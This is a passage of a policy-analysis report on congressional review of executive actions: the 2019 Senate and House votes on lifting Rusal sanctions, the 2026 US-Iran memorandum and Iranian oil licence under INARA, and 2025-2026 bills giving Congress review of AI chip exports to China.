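On January 16, McConnell said that Democrats wanted to overrule career civil servants to pick a fight with the president. Schumer spoke next and appealed for two or three more Republican votes. He told Republicans that they had to choose between being tough on Putin and going easy on him, and accused them of being afraid to break with Trump. Both speeches are in the Congressional Record's *Disapproving the President's Proposal to Take an Action* (2019). Schumer's approach may have made it harder to win over the last few Republicans, because he was asking them to vote against Trump as well as the deal. The motion to end debate failed with 57 votes.

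Steny Hoyer, the House majority leader, had asked Mnuchin on the days of the Senate votes to wait until February 28 so that committees could hold hearings. According to Hoyer, the Treasury decided to go ahead once the cloture vote failed.

The House voted on Hoyer's own resolution, H.J. Res. 30, on January 17. His party controlled the House, so he didn't need section 216 to get it to the floor. All 226 Democrats who voted supported it, as did 136 Republicans, and 53 Republicans opposed it, according to ProPublica's *House Vote 42*. Nobody defended the delisting in the debate. The only Republican who spoke, Michael McCaul, the party's senior member on the Foreign Affairs Committee, supported the resolution.

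That day, Schumer asked the Senate to vote on the House resolution with a 60-vote threshold. McConnell objected (Congressional Record, 2019), and the review period ended at midnight. The House resolution stayed on the Senate calendar, and the Senate never passed it (LegiScan, *US HJR30*, 2019).

OFAC removed the companies from its list on January 27, nine days later than planned. Willkie's *Rusal and two other energy companies removed from SDN list* (2019) says the Treasury was satisfied that the companies had cut themselves off from Deripaska's control.

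### How close Congress came

Opponents of lifting the sanctions were three votes short of cloture. The party breakdown in CQ's *2019 Key Votes* (2020) shows that one of the two independents who sat with the Democrats didn't vote. With him present, they needed two more Republicans, which is why Schumer told the Senate that "two small votes" stood in the way.

They were much further from overriding a veto.

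| Hurdle | Votes needed if everyone votes | Support | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate cloture | 60 | 58, counting the absent independent | 2 |
| Senate override | 67 | 58, counting the absent independent | 9 |
| House override | 290 | 362 | None |

The House had 72 votes more than it needed to override a veto, but an override also required two-thirds of the Senate. Trump needed only 34 senators to sustain a veto, and 42 had just voted his way.

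The House total also probably exaggerates Republican opposition. About 72 percent of the Republicans who voted in the House opposed the delisting, compared with 21 percent in the Senate. Fortune's *Republicans Go Against Trump to Back Bid to Keep Deripaska Sanctions* (2019) pointed out that House Republicans could back the resolution knowing it had no chance of final passage. Some of them would presumably have voted differently if their votes could have overridden Trump.

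If Congress had included a limit on Senate debate in section 216, 57 votes would have been enough to pass the resolution in the Senate. Both chambers would then almost certainly have passed it, and Trump would have had to accept it or veto a measure keeping sanctions on companies tied to a Putin ally while Special Counsel Robert Mueller was still investigating Russian interference in the 2016 election. That would have been embarrassing, but it would hardly have delayed the relief. If both chambers had passed the resolution on January 17 and Trump had vetoed it the next day, OFAC could have lifted the sanctions on January 29, two days later than it did.

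### Whether Deripaska had lost control

The best argument for the deal was that the sanctions had worked. The Treasury had listed the companies because Deripaska controlled them, and they had agreed to change their ownership and boards to get off the list. Crapo said the United States had to offer a way off the list to those who earned it, because otherwise companies would turn to the courts or evade the sanctions. If Congress had rejected the deal after eight months of negotiations, the next company would have had less reason to negotiate.

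Crapo also warned that Putin might nationalize Rusal if the sanctions stayed. The Kremlin would then control the company directly, and Deripaska might even profit. This was speculation, but it was a fair reason to doubt that keeping the sanctions would weaken Russia's hold on Rusal.

Opponents doubted that Deripaska had really lost control. Representative Jim Himes, a Connecticut Democrat who said he had spent hours studying the agreement, pointed out that Deripaska would vote 35 percent of the shares in En+ and that people and firms connected to him would own another 28 percent. The Treasury answered that independent people would vote those shares. Himes said he had asked three times who they were and received no names.

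The names mattered because Deripaska could still win a simple majority under the agreement, even with the trust voting against him. If every share voted, he would need just over 15 percent in addition to his own 35 percent, or a little more than a quarter of the shares he didn't own. The connected shareholders held almost twice the extra votes he would need, so the limit on his voting power depended heavily on whether the people voting their shares were truly independent. The agreement also gave some protection by letting him nominate only a third of En+'s directors.

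In the Senate Banking Committee's *Brown Statement On Resolution Of Disapproval Of Treasury's Decision*, Senator Sherrod Brown, the committee's senior Democrat, argued that formal independence means less in a country where Kremlin operatives give the orders. OFAC can check board minutes, but it can't easily detect orders given by phone.

Senator Robert Menendez complained that the deal would let Deripaska use shares to pay off a large debt to VTB, which was under some US sanctions. The Treasury had stressed that Deripaska would get no cash. That was accurate but left out an important benefit, since paying off a debt would make him better off even if he received no money.

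The two sides also disagreed about the purpose of the sanctions. Representative Adam Schiff said they were meant to influence the Kremlin, and that its behavior had not changed. The Treasury said the aim in this case was to separate the companies from Deripaska. The April 2018 announcement supports Schiff, because it presented the whole set of sanctions as a response to Russian conduct. But if Rusal had to stay on the list until Russia left Crimea, the sanctions would give its managers no reason to push Deripaska out.

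McCaul took a position between the two, saying Congress should allow sanctions to end once they had achieved their goals, but he wasn't convinced that these had. This seems to be the strongest case for the resolution. The United States needs to keep its promises of relief, but that doesn't settle whether 44.95 percent was low enough. Hoyer also doubted that the Treasury had used its full leverage.

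Himes saw no need to hurry, because aluminum was cheaper than it had been before the sanctions. But the general licenses had kept Rusal's metal on the market, so the price was weak evidence of what would happen if the licenses expired.

### What the review changed

The waiting period did little harm to the Treasury or the companies. The licenses had been preventing the worst damage to Rusal's customers since 2018, months before the review began. The companies also still had restructuring to finish, and the delisting was delayed when their deadline was moved to January 28, by which time the review period had ended.

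There is no direct evidence that the expected vote shaped the Treasury's terms. OFAC negotiated knowing that it would have to defend the result to a Congress that had passed the 2017 sanctions law almost unanimously. The terms went beyond cutting Deripaska's stake in En+ to just below 50 percent, the level at which OFAC's rules automatically extend an owner's sanctions to his company, and OFAC called the reporting requirements unprecedented. Fear of a hostile vote could explain some of this, but OFAC had listed En+ because Deripaska owned or controlled it, so it needed to limit his control even without congressional review.

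After the report went to Congress, the Treasury made no visible concession on the terms, but it apparently considered giving Congress more time. Representative Lloyd Doggett said Mnuchin had suggested he was open to a meaningful extension, then went silent. Together with Hoyer's account, this suggests that the risk of the Treasury losing the Senate vote gave Congress some leverage until cloture failed. But Doggett and Hoyer both opposed the deal, and Mnuchin may have remembered the conversations differently.

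The review did produce a detailed public record. Schumer had the whole report printed in the Congressional Record, including the share transfers, board changes and monitoring rules. The companies also agreed to let the Treasury share the full agreement with congressional leaders and committees. Members still complained that they couldn't get the names of the new directors or a classified assessment of Deripaska's influence. Richard Neal, chairman of the House Ways and Means Committee, said the Treasury had confirmed receiving his request for a delay but never answered it.

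Congress had no formal role once the companies were off the sanctions list. The companies would send their certifications to OFAC, and Brown could only promise to insist on regular reports. INARA, by contrast, provided for continuing reports to Congress and a fast-track vote on restoring sanctions.

The political consequences were modest. Mnuchin and his staff had to spend days defending the deal, and Trump lost the House vote, with most of his own party voting against him. Schumer accused the 42 Republicans who blocked the resolution in the Senate of choosing "to stand with Vladimir Putin". The 11 Republican senators who opposed Trump don't seem to have suffered much for it either, and one of them, Rubio, later became his secretary of state.

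### After the delisting

Deripaska remained under sanctions. He sued the Treasury in March 2019 to get off the list, but a federal court dismissed the case in 2021, and he lost his appeal in 2022.

The United States did not put Rusal or En+ back on the sanctions list when Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. In April 2024 it banned imports of newly produced Russian aluminum but still did not relist Rusal. This doesn't prove that the 2019 agreement worked, because the price shock of 2018 had given Washington good reason to leave Rusal off the list even if it doubted that Deripaska had given up control.

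## The 2026 Iran memorandum and sanctions relief during the review period

INARA was still in force in June 2026, when President Trump signed a memorandum with Iran that included commitments on its nuclear program. The law bars a president from easing statutory sanctions for 30 days after he sends Congress such an agreement. Trump sent the memorandum on June 18, and four days later the Treasury licensed sales of Iranian oil. His administration relied on an unpublished legal opinion. Congress apparently never voted on the relief. The Treasury revoked the license on July 7, as the truce with Iran collapsed.

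### The memorandum with Iran

American and Israeli attacks twice interrupted nuclear talks between the United States and Iran, in June 2025 and February 2026. The two governments resumed talks after a ceasefire in April. Iran was trying to close the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route out of the Persian Gulf for much of the world's oil, and the United States was blockading Iranian shipping in response, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Possible U.S.-Iran Agreement* (2026).

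Trump announced on June 14 that a deal was complete, and Vice President JD Vance said both sides had signed it electronically that day. The Free Press' *The Iran Deal Trump Can’t Legally Make* recounts that Trump formally signed it on June 17 at the Palace of Versailles. Under the 14-point memorandum, the two sides would reopen the strait, the United States would lift its blockade, and both sides would negotiate a final deal within 60 days, a deadline they could extend.

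Paragraphs 8 and 9 contained the nuclear terms. Iran reaffirmed that it would not procure or develop nuclear weapons. The two governments agreed to settle what would happen to Iran's enriched uranium, with the minimum being to dilute it on site under the supervision of the IAEA, the UN's nuclear inspectors. They left future enrichment to the talks. Until a final deal, Iran would "maintain the current status quo of its nuclear program", while the United States would impose no new sanctions and send no more forces to the region.

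In paragraph 10 of the memorandum, the United States promised that the Treasury would issue, "immediately upon the signing", waivers covering Iranian oil exports as well as banking, insurance and transport. It also promised to make frozen Iranian assets available and to help plan at least $300 billion of reconstruction.

In paragraph 7, the United States went further and promised to end all its sanctions as part of a final deal. Orde Kittrie, a law professor who once negotiated nuclear agreements for the State Department, points out in the International Law and Security Forum's *Five Key Legal Questions About the June 2026 U.S.-Iran Memorandum of Understanding* that Trump could not do this alone. He could waive many of the statutory sanctions, but unless Iran changed its conduct, he probably needed Congress to end those on missiles and human rights. A final deal on these terms would therefore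 have needed a new law or a treaty, whatever INARA required. Congress had already given him the power to issue the oil waivers, and INARA only required him to wait before using it.

### What INARA required and what Trump did

Trump at first seemed happy to involve Congress. On June 16 he said that he had never thought about it but liked the idea, and added "Send it to Congress, please", according to *Uncertifiable and Illegal, but Probably Unstoppable* (Misztal, 2026), a paper for JINSA, a Washington institute that opposed the deal. If he really had never thought about it, he had agreed to immediate oil waivers without considering the review period.

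The text reached Congress the day after the Versailles signing, within INARA's five-day limit even if the days are counted from June 14. In *Why Hasn’t the Trump Administration Complied with the Law* (2026), published in Small Wars Journal on July 1, Kittrie and Duncan Hollis, another former State Department treaty lawyer, compared INARA's other requirements with the public record.

| INARA's requirement | What the administration did |
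|---|---|
| Send the agreement within five days | Sent the three-page text on June 18 |
| Send side agreements and related documents with it | No public sign that it sent any |
| Send the secretary of state's assessment of verification | No public sign of one |
| Send the president's certification | None by July 1 |
| Grant no relief from statutory sanctions for 30 days | Licensed Iranian oil sales on June 22 |

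The administration evidently had side agreements to send to Congress. Vance said the deal included "gentlemen's agreements", some written and some oral. Steve Witkoff, Trump's special envoy, reportedly mentioned a side letter in which Iran invited the IAEA to inspect its nuclear sites and find its enriched uranium. The administration might have argued, as Obama's supporters did in 2015, that it could leave out this letter because the United States was not a party to it. But the understandings Vance described were part of the American deal.

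The certification INARA required would have been awkward, which gave the administration a reason besides the 30-day wait to prefer that the law didn't apply. Trump would have had to certify that the memorandum provided an adequate framework to ensure that Iran's nuclear activities did not threaten American security. Secretary of State Marco Rubio would have had to assess how well the United States could verify Iran's promises, and the memorandum contained no inspection system beyond the reference to IAEA supervision of the dilution. Kittrie suggests Trump might have certified it as a step toward a final agreement that would meet the test. Misztal thought nobody could certify it in good faith.

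The missing papers also make it unclear when the ban on relief should have ended. If the June 18 submission started the review period, the period ran from June 19 to July 18, counting the days as Congress did in 2015. But the House argued that year that the period begins only when the president has submitted everything. On that view, the 2026 period never began and the ban had no end date. The Treasury issued its license too early under either reading.

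### General License X

The license that OFAC announced in *Issuance of Iran-related General License* (2026) was valid until August 21. It let anyone produce, ship, insure, finance or buy Iranian crude oil, petroleum products and petrochemicals. Buyers could pay in dollars and import the oil into the United States, according to the National Law Review. They still couldn't deal with groups on the State Department's terrorism list, including Iran's Revolutionary Guards, who are heavily involved in the country's energy industry. This restriction must have put off some cautious companies.

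In FDD's *Treasury License for Iranian Petroleum Is Unwise* (2026), Kittrie and Miad Maleki, a former Treasury official, estimated that the relief freed about 67 million barrels of stranded oil, worth $8 billion to $9 billion, and could restore exports worth up to $120 million to $135 million a day. Both opposed the license, and their figures are for what Iran could sell. At that daily rate, exports over the 15 days before the license was revoked would have been worth at most about $2 billion, plus whatever stranded oil Iran managed to sell.

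INARA's ban covers only statutory sanctions. The administration might argue that the license didn't touch any, because OFAC issues many of its licenses under the president's emergency powers. But OFAC's *General License X* lists among its authorities the Iranian Financial Sanctions Regulations, which carry out sanctions that Congress imposed on foreign banks dealing with Iran. FDD adds that two of Congress's oil sanctions laws stayed formally in force while the administration declined to enforce them. INARA also forbids a president to "refrain from applying" statutory sanctions under a covered agreement, so he can't avoid the ban simply by never signing a waiver.

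### The unpublished legal opinion

Semafor reported that Vance said a memo from the Office of Legal Counsel, the Justice Department office that issues legal opinions for the executive branch, had made officials "quite confident that we can temporarily lift those sanctions without going to Congress". According to Hollis and Kittrie, neither Congress nor the public had seen the memo by July 1. It does not appear to have been released since, and in August the congressional news service Legis1 still had only Vance's claim to report.

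So the administration's reasoning is unknown, but Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor who ran the Office of Legal Counsel under George W. Bush, had already set out its likely arguments. He concluded in Executive Functions' *The President is Legally Barred from Waiving Iranian Sanctions* that INARA did apply.

One argument that the memorandum fell outside INARA is that it was only a plan for later nuclear talks. The Congressional Research Service had explored this argument on June 17, before it had an official text of the memorandum. INARA doesn't define when an agreement relates to Iran's nuclear program, so it might not cover a promise to negotiate limits later, an "agreement to agree". It also might not cover an agreement that mentions nuclear safeguards but contains nothing to verify or assess. The Service added that Congress may have wanted to review such agreements anyway, since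 they could still lead to sanctions relief.

The memorandum's text doesn't fit this exception well. Iran's pledges to freeze its nuclear program and not to develop nuclear weapons took effect immediately, and Goldsmith thinks either one is enough to bring the memorandum under INARA. The administration's statements also make the exception harder to defend. Trump boasted that Iran had agreed never to have a nuclear weapon. When the Treasury issued the license, Secretary Scott Bessent said Iran had committed to keep the strait open and to admit IAEA inspectors, according to gCaptain, a shipping news site. If inspectors were part of the reason for the relief, it's hard to argue that the relief was unrelated to Iran's nuclear program.

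Unfortunately, the exception also favors weaker agreements. A president who gets firm, verifiable nuclear limits from Iran has to wait 30 days before granting relief, while one who gets only vague promises has a better argument for granting it immediately.

Goldsmith thought the administration's best argument might be that INARA covers only the 2015 deal. Parts of the law refer to the negotiations of that time, but its main requirements apply to "the President" and cover any nuclear agreement with Iran. Rubio himself testified in 2025 that Congress had a right to weigh in on "any deal", as Misztal notes.

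The administration could also claim that the ban on relief starts only if the president submits an agreement under INARA. The Congressional Research Service seemed to accept a similar reading when it wrote that the administration could waive sanctions immediately if it decided it didn't have to submit the agreement. Goldsmith disagrees, because the ban also covers the time the law allows for submission, whether or not the president uses it. Both could be right if the Congressional Research Service was only describing what would happen if nobody overruled the administration. After June 18, the administration would also have had to explain why sending the text to Congress didn't count as a submission.

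The president's constitutional power over diplomacy does not seem to override INARA's limits on sanctions relief. The Supreme Court has recognized his unique role in communicating with foreign governments, and the Office of Legal Counsel reads that role very broadly. But Goldsmith knows of no decision that lets a president ignore the conditions Congress attached to a power because they interfere with a negotiation. Trump was free to negotiate as he liked, but he needed powers that Congress had given him to deliver the oil relief, and INARA limited those powers for 30 days.

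On the public record, the administration probably broke the law. Lawyers on different sides of the deal reached this conclusion. Kittrie wanted Congress to block the license, and he and Hollis said they differed on Iran policy. Tess Bridgeman, a former legal adviser on Obama's National Security Council, welcomed the memorandum but still concluded that INARA covered it. The administration's unpublished memo might contain a better argument than these lawyers anticipated, but if it did, the administration would have had good reason to publish it.

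### What senators demanded and what Congress did

Senators of both parties called for a review before they had seen the text. On June 14, Lindsey Graham, a Republican, wrote that the law required any nuclear deal with Iran to go to Congress for a review and a vote. Tim Kaine, a Democrat who had helped write INARA, said the next day that he agreed with his Republican colleagues, according to Roll Call's *Congress must review Iran agreement, senators say*. John Thune, the Republican majority leader, said there might be a vote at some point, perhaps on a resolution of disapproval.

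Republican leaders, however, were already moving toward the view that the memorandum was an agreement to negotiate and did not need review yet. Jewish Insider's *Some senators say Iran deal can skip Congress — for now* (2026) reported that they were discussing the memorandum's contents with the administration. Josh Hawley, who had voted to keep sanctions on Rusal in 2019, called it "a template for further negotiations". John Kennedy, another Republican who had opposed Trump on Rusal, thought Congress should vote only on a final deal.

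Kaine told the same outlet that he wasn't sure Trump had to submit the memorandum if it dealt only with the ceasefire, the ports and the strait, but that nuclear terms might change that. The text released two days later included nuclear terms. By then Kaine had also warned that opponents would struggle to find 60 votes in the Senate.

Many Democrats disliked the memorandum but wanted the war to end. Chris Murphy called the reported terms a surrender to Iran but said he would support them. A vote to disapprove the deal could have looked like a vote to resume the war, which Democrats had spent months trying to stop. Semafor's *Republicans and Democrats unite* reported that Democrats who thought INARA covered the memorandum might not press the point on the floor.

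Republicans had more reason to object on the merits, and some did. But on June 23, the day after the Treasury issued the license, Kennedy said it was only fair to wait until the 60 days were up (Weiss, *Congress rebukes Iran conflict, Trump with war powers resolution*). The 30-day review period would have ended long before the 60 days were up.

House Democrats Gregory Meeks, Jim Himes and Adam Smith wrote to Rubio demanding the full text, any accompanying agreements and an explanation of the sanctions relief. A State Department spokesman replied that the administration regularly kept Congress informed, Axios reported. On July 1, Hollis and Kittrie were still urging Congress to make the White House explain itself.

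Neither chamber appears to have voted on a resolution of disapproval. INARA has no expedited procedure for such a resolution, so Schumer could not force a vote from the minority as he had on Rusal in 2019.

Misztal predicted on June 17 that a veto-proof majority against the deal was "all but unthinkable" unless the final text was even worse than the leaked one or the administration flagrantly defied the law. Five days later the Treasury granted the relief without waiting for congressional review, and no such majority formed. Members may have been less angry about the breach than he expected, or may have cared more about keeping the truce. Congress apparently held no vote that would show which explanation is right.

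Congress did vote on the war, but its June 23 resolution directing Trump to end hostilities concerned the use of force, so it did not affect the oil license. On July 23, after the truce had collapsed, the House passed another war powers resolution 214 to 208, and the Senate blocked a similar one 49 to 47, according to Reuters' *US House votes to curb Trump's Iran war powers*.

### Who could have sued

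A plaintiff in federal court needs standing, which means an actual injury that the defendant caused and that a court could remedy. Goldsmith doubted that anyone could show standing to challenge the oil license. INARA doesn't authorize Congress or its members to sue, and members who claim that a president has ignored a law rarely get standing.

He also thought a court might dismiss a suit by members of Congress because INARA gives Congress a fast-track procedure for disapproving an agreement. But that fast track covers only later bills to restore sanctions. A court could still tell members to pass a law instead of suing, even if they had little chance of passing one.

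A company that competes with Iranian oil producers might claim that the license cost it money. It would have to show that the license caused the loss, rather than the reopening of the strait or another change in the oil market, and that a court order would remedy the loss.

Goldsmith thought a contract dispute had a better chance of getting a court to decide whether INARA applied. If a buyer agreed to take Iranian oil and then refused to pay, arguing that INARA made the license unlawful, the seller would clearly have an injury, and the court might have to rule on the question. But Goldsmith wasn't sure such a case would arise, and the license lasted 15 days, which left little time for one.

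Law firms noticed that INARA might restrict the relief. Steptoe's *US provides temporary Iran sanctions relief* warned clients of this but added that there might be few effective ways to challenge the relief. Such warnings may have made some companies more careful, though they had more obvious concerns, such as the license's short life and the Revolutionary Guards' role in the oil trade. Accounts of the license through August mention no lawsuit, and the license was no longer in effect by late July.

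### Bridgeman's case for repeal

Bridgeman argued in Just Security's *Time to Repeal INARA and Move Forward with the Iran MoU* that Congress should repeal the law. She wrote that Trump could keep the memorandum from Congress, submit it but grant sanctions relief without waiting for the review, or submit it and wait about 35 days, including the time for submission. In her view, the first two options would break the law. The third would delay relief that the United States had promised to grant immediately, which she feared would wreck the ceasefire.

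Her argument is much more persuasive for 2026 than for 2015. Iran wasn't due to get its main relief under the 2015 deal for months, so Obama lost nothing by waiting. The 2026 memorandum tied early oil sales to the reopening of the strait, during a truce that either side could end at any time. If Iran had reopened the strait and then learned that it had to wait a month to sell the oil, it might well have closed the strait again.

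INARA also gave Trump a reason to leave nuclear limits out of the truce. By Kaine's test, he might have been able to trade oil relief for an open strait without any review if the truce had not covered Iran's nuclear program. Adding the nuclear freeze triggered the 30-day wait, although INARA's sponsors presumably wanted presidents to get such limits.

But the United States chose to promise immediate waivers while the law was in force. It could have promised them for the 31st day, or tried to arrange some other benefit for Iran in the meantime. Trump could also have asked Congress to end the wait early with a resolution of approval. His party controlled both chambers, he had asked who wouldn't approve the deal, and at least one Democratic critic of the deal was willing to support it. He might not have gotten 60 votes in the Senate, but there is no sign that he tried.

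Bridgeman's fallback was to amend INARA to let a president grant relief during the review. That would protect a ceasefire, but Congress would be reviewing a deal after Iran had started collecting the money. A compromise might let oil sales begin immediately but hold the proceeds in a blocked account until the review ended. The Treasury used blocked accounts when it wound down the license in July. Iran would have found this less attractive than cash and might have refused.

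Misztal instead wanted a law requiring congressional approval before any waiver of Iran sanctions took effect. But Trump could have vetoed it, and nothing in the June debate suggests that two-thirds of each chamber would have voted to override him.

### The collapse of the truce

The memorandum collapsed on July 7, when the United States stepped up its strikes on Iran in response to Iranian attacks on shipping in the strait, according to Legis1. The same day, OFAC revoked the license and replaced it with a ten-day wind-down. *General License X1* (2026) gave companies until July 17 to finish business they had already begun, but did not let them buy or load more oil. It required any payment to a sanctioned party to go into a blocked account in the United States.

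The revocation notice gave no reason, but the timing suggests that the fighting prompted it. There is no evidence that INARA or the complaints in Congress contributed to the revocation. A week earlier, FDD had called on Congress to block the license, but Congress had not acted. The administration had not conceded that it should have waited, either.

The review therefore didn't delay the relief, which ended because fighting resumed. But if Trump had observed the review period, the Treasury could not have issued the license until July 19 at the earliest, 12 days after the truce collapsed, so Iran would have had no oil license under the memorandum. The wait had made almost no difference to Obama's deal or to Rusal, but here it would have covered the whole time the license was in effect, including the wind-down.

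This assumes that events would otherwise have gone the same way. Iran might have refused to sign without a promise of immediate relief, or the truce might have ended sooner. But early relief didn't bring much stability. The law firm WilmerHale reported in *New Iran Authorization Implements Memorandum Of Understanding*, published on Mondaq, that the strait had reopened, closed and reopened between the signing and late June.

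The 60-day negotiating period ended on August 17 without a final deal, and Bessent announced new economic measures against Iran. Congress therefore never found out whether Trump would have submitted a final deal. Republicans such as Todd Young had expected him to, while Brian Schatz, a Democrat, had predicted that the administration would try to avoid doing so.

INARA has no expiry date, but some of the sanctions it protects do. The Iran Sanctions Act of 1996, which requires sanctions on people who invest in Iran's oil industry or supply the country with refined fuel, was due to lapse on December 31, 2026 unless Congress extended it, according to *US Congress research service updates Iran sanctions report* (Lester, 2026). The United States could still punish the same conduct under other laws and executive orders. But INARA bars relief only from statutory sanctions during the review period,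 so each sanctions law that lapses increases the relief a president can grant without waiting for the review to end.

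## Bills to give Congress review of AI chip exports

The closest attempt to apply a review period to AI covers chip exports. The AI OVERWATCH Act, introduced in December 2025, would make the Commerce Department notify Congress and wait at least 30 days before licensing sales of advanced AI chips to China and other adversaries. A House committee approved it 42 to 2 in January 2026. By early December, congressional leaders had agreed to put a version in the annual defense bill, which had not yet passed. A second bill, the No Advanced Chips for the CCP (Chinese Communist Party) Act, would require Congress to approve each shipment to China. Both bills would limit a rival's access to computing power without restricting how American companies use their own.

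### How the H200 became exportable

AI companies train and run their models on graphics processing units, chips that carry out many calculations in parallel. American companies, chiefly Nvidia and AMD, design the most powerful ones, and partners such as TSMC in Taiwan manufacture them. China's factories can't make enough advanced chips to meet demand from Chinese AI companies, so export controls can hold those companies back.

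For years the US government treated its export controls on AI chips as a non-negotiable security measure, Khawam writes. In April 2025, the Trump administration banned sales to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to fall just below the existing limits. It reversed the ban in July, and in December it said it would also permit sales of Nvidia's far more powerful H200 and AMD's MI325X.

The Commerce Department turned this into a rule in January 2026. Until then it had applied a "presumption of denial," meaning it would normally refuse licenses to sell these chips to China. The new rule replaced that with case-by-case review. Exporters had to attest that their Chinese customers screened users to keep out the military, and shipments of each chip to China could not exceed half of that chip's US sales. The government would also collect a 25 percent tariff. Even with the cap, China could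 buy the equivalent of nearly 900,000 H200 chips, about twice what its own factories were expected to produce in 2026.

The administration could make these changes without a vote because Congress had delegated export licensing to the executive, much as it had given Obama the waivers he used for Iran. By May 11, Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Of these, 150,000 were to go to Tencent and 75,000 to Alibaba, both of which the Pentagon now lists as Chinese military companies.

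By then, though, Nvidia and AMD had not shipped any of these chips. The Chinese government had at first told its technology companies to pause their orders, and strict American licensing terms delayed shipments further. Nvidia later stopped H200 shipments to China altogether.

### What the AI OVERWATCH Act would require

Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the *AI OVERWATCH Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) on December 18, 2025. The original text would require Commerce to send each license application to his committee and the Senate Banking Committee at least 30 days before approving it. This would apply to buyers in China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba, among others, and to their subsidiaries elsewhere. The bill also forbids general licenses, which the Treasury used for Iranian oil and Russian diesel, so Commerce couldn't authorize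 sales to every Chinese buyer at once.

With each application, Commerce would have to name the buyer, state the number of chips, and certify three things:

- Enforceable safeguards ensure that the buyer "has not, does not, and will not" support its country's military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities.
- The sale will not leave American buyers short of chips.
- The sale will not reduce the US lead over the buyer's country in total installed computing power.

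An honest official would struggle to make the first certification for a company on the Pentagon's list. But Congress couldn't reject a certification, so an official willing to sign anyway could send the application forward.

Congress could block a license by enacting a joint resolution within the 30-day review period. The original bill uses the Senate's fast-track procedure for arms sales, so supporters of a resolution wouldn't need to win a cloture vote. Neither INARA nor section 216 removed that requirement. The House procedure is weaker because members couldn't force a resolution out of committee.

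Mast's committee rewrote the bill in January, extending the review period to 60 days during the summer recess. It also split the chips into two groups, mainly by how fast they process data and move it to and from memory. The H200 and MI325X would remain subject to notice and possible disapproval. Commerce would have to deny every application for more powerful chips, such as Nvidia's top Blackwell models. The bill gives the president no emergency waiver for these chips and no way to ask Congress for an exception, so allowing their export would require a new law.

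The ban also covers some less powerful chips first marketed after January 1, 2026. This means Nvidia couldn't design a new chip to fall just below the limit, as it did with the H20.

Other provisions would take effect without a later vote in Congress. The bill would cancel existing licenses for covered chips, including those issued under the January rule. Commerce would then have to deny new applications until 14 days after the administration sent Congress an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy", a plan for staying ahead of China. Commerce couldn't change the technical thresholds for at least 24 months after Congress received the strategy. After that, a change would require the agreement of other agencies, 30 days' consultation with Congress, and a finding that it would not harm national security.

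The cancellation and freeze would do more to stop H200 sales than the review period. An administration that wanted to sell the chips would have to produce the strategy first, and any delay would prolong the freeze. Once licensing resumed, though, the president would again have the advantage, because opponents would need a veto-proof majority to block a sale.

### From the committee vote to the defense bill

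The Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on January 21, 2026, by 42 votes to 2, with one member voting present. Roll Call (2026) described the Trump White House as a prominent opponent of the policy. The committee vote doesn't show how many Republicans would vote to override a veto of a resolution blocking a particular sale. The full House passed the 2017 Russia sanctions law almost unanimously, yet 53 House Republicans backed the Rusal delisting less than two years later.

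The committee does not appear to have voted on the AI OVERWATCH Act again in April. At its April 22 meeting, it approved export control measures including the MATCH Act, which concerns chipmaking equipment, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026). FDD Action, an advocacy group affiliated with the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, listed fifteen bills for that meeting in its *Action Alert* (2026). The AI OVERWATCH Act wasn't among them, although the group had endorsed it. Reports of a second vote probably stem from confusion with the other bills.

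Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, introduced a Senate companion, S. 4456, on April 30. PRIA's *AI OVERWATCH Act* lists the 30-day wait, the license cancellation and the 24-month lock on thresholds among the Senate bill's main terms. The bill's 60-day summer period runs from July 10 to September 7, the same dates as in INARA and section 216.

Banks then got a version into the Senate's annual defense bill in July. This gave it a better chance of becoming law, because Congress has passed a defense bill every year for half a century and a president who vetoes one also holds up everything else in it. But the year before, the White House and Nvidia had managed to get another of his chip bills, the GAIN AI Act, removed from the defense bill. It would have given American customers priority over Chinese ones.

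In 2026, Republican Speaker Mike Johnson and Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader expected to succeed him in January, both supported adding chip restrictions to the final defense bill. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that the White House had contributed language on Chinese companies' use of chips in overseas data centers but had not endorsed the bill.

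On December 3, Senate Banking Committee Chairman Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to attach it. Eastland reported this in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, citing people familiar with the talks, who said negotiators had made few changes. Leaders had not yet released the final text, and neither chamber had voted on it.

The Senate version of the AI OVERWATCH Act may not include the House bill's disapproval vote. FDD Action's summary of the House bill, *H.R. 6875, the AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), explains how Congress could block a license by joint resolution. Its summary of the Senate companion, *S. 4456, AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), mentions only certifications and 30 days' notice. *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), from Senator Jim Banks's office, lists certifications and licensing rules but no vote. Without fast-track procedures, senators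 could still introduce a bill to stop a sale, but they would need the majority leader's cooperation and usually 60 votes.

The certifications in Banks's version also seem easier to make. His office says Commerce would have to certify that a sale wouldn't undermine American supply, break existing rules on who may use the chips, or help unauthorized users gain remote access. Mast's original text would require officials to vouch for the buyer's past and future conduct.

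The length of the ban on the most powerful chips changed too. Bloomberg Law's *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia's China Win* (2026) reported that the January committee version would have kept the ban for at least two years. Lau and colleagues describe a November draft as a permanent ban, while Eastland reported in December that it would last at least 18 months. These could partly be different descriptions of the same rule, since a ban with no expiry date may still allow officials to raise the thresholds later.

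The difference between 18 and 24 months could determine whether Trump has time to loosen the rules before he leaves office. An 18-month period starting in December 2026 would end in June 2028, leaving him seven months. A 24-month period starting in late January 2027 would outlast his presidency.

### One license under the two bills

Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois Democrat, introduced the No Advanced Chips for the CCP Act in August 2025, before the H200 decision. According to congress.wiki, the bill would require Commerce to complete a security review of each shipment to China, and Congress to then pass a joint resolution approving that shipment. The bill exempts humanitarian uses, US diplomatic posts in China, and chips going back to their owners after repair or replacement.

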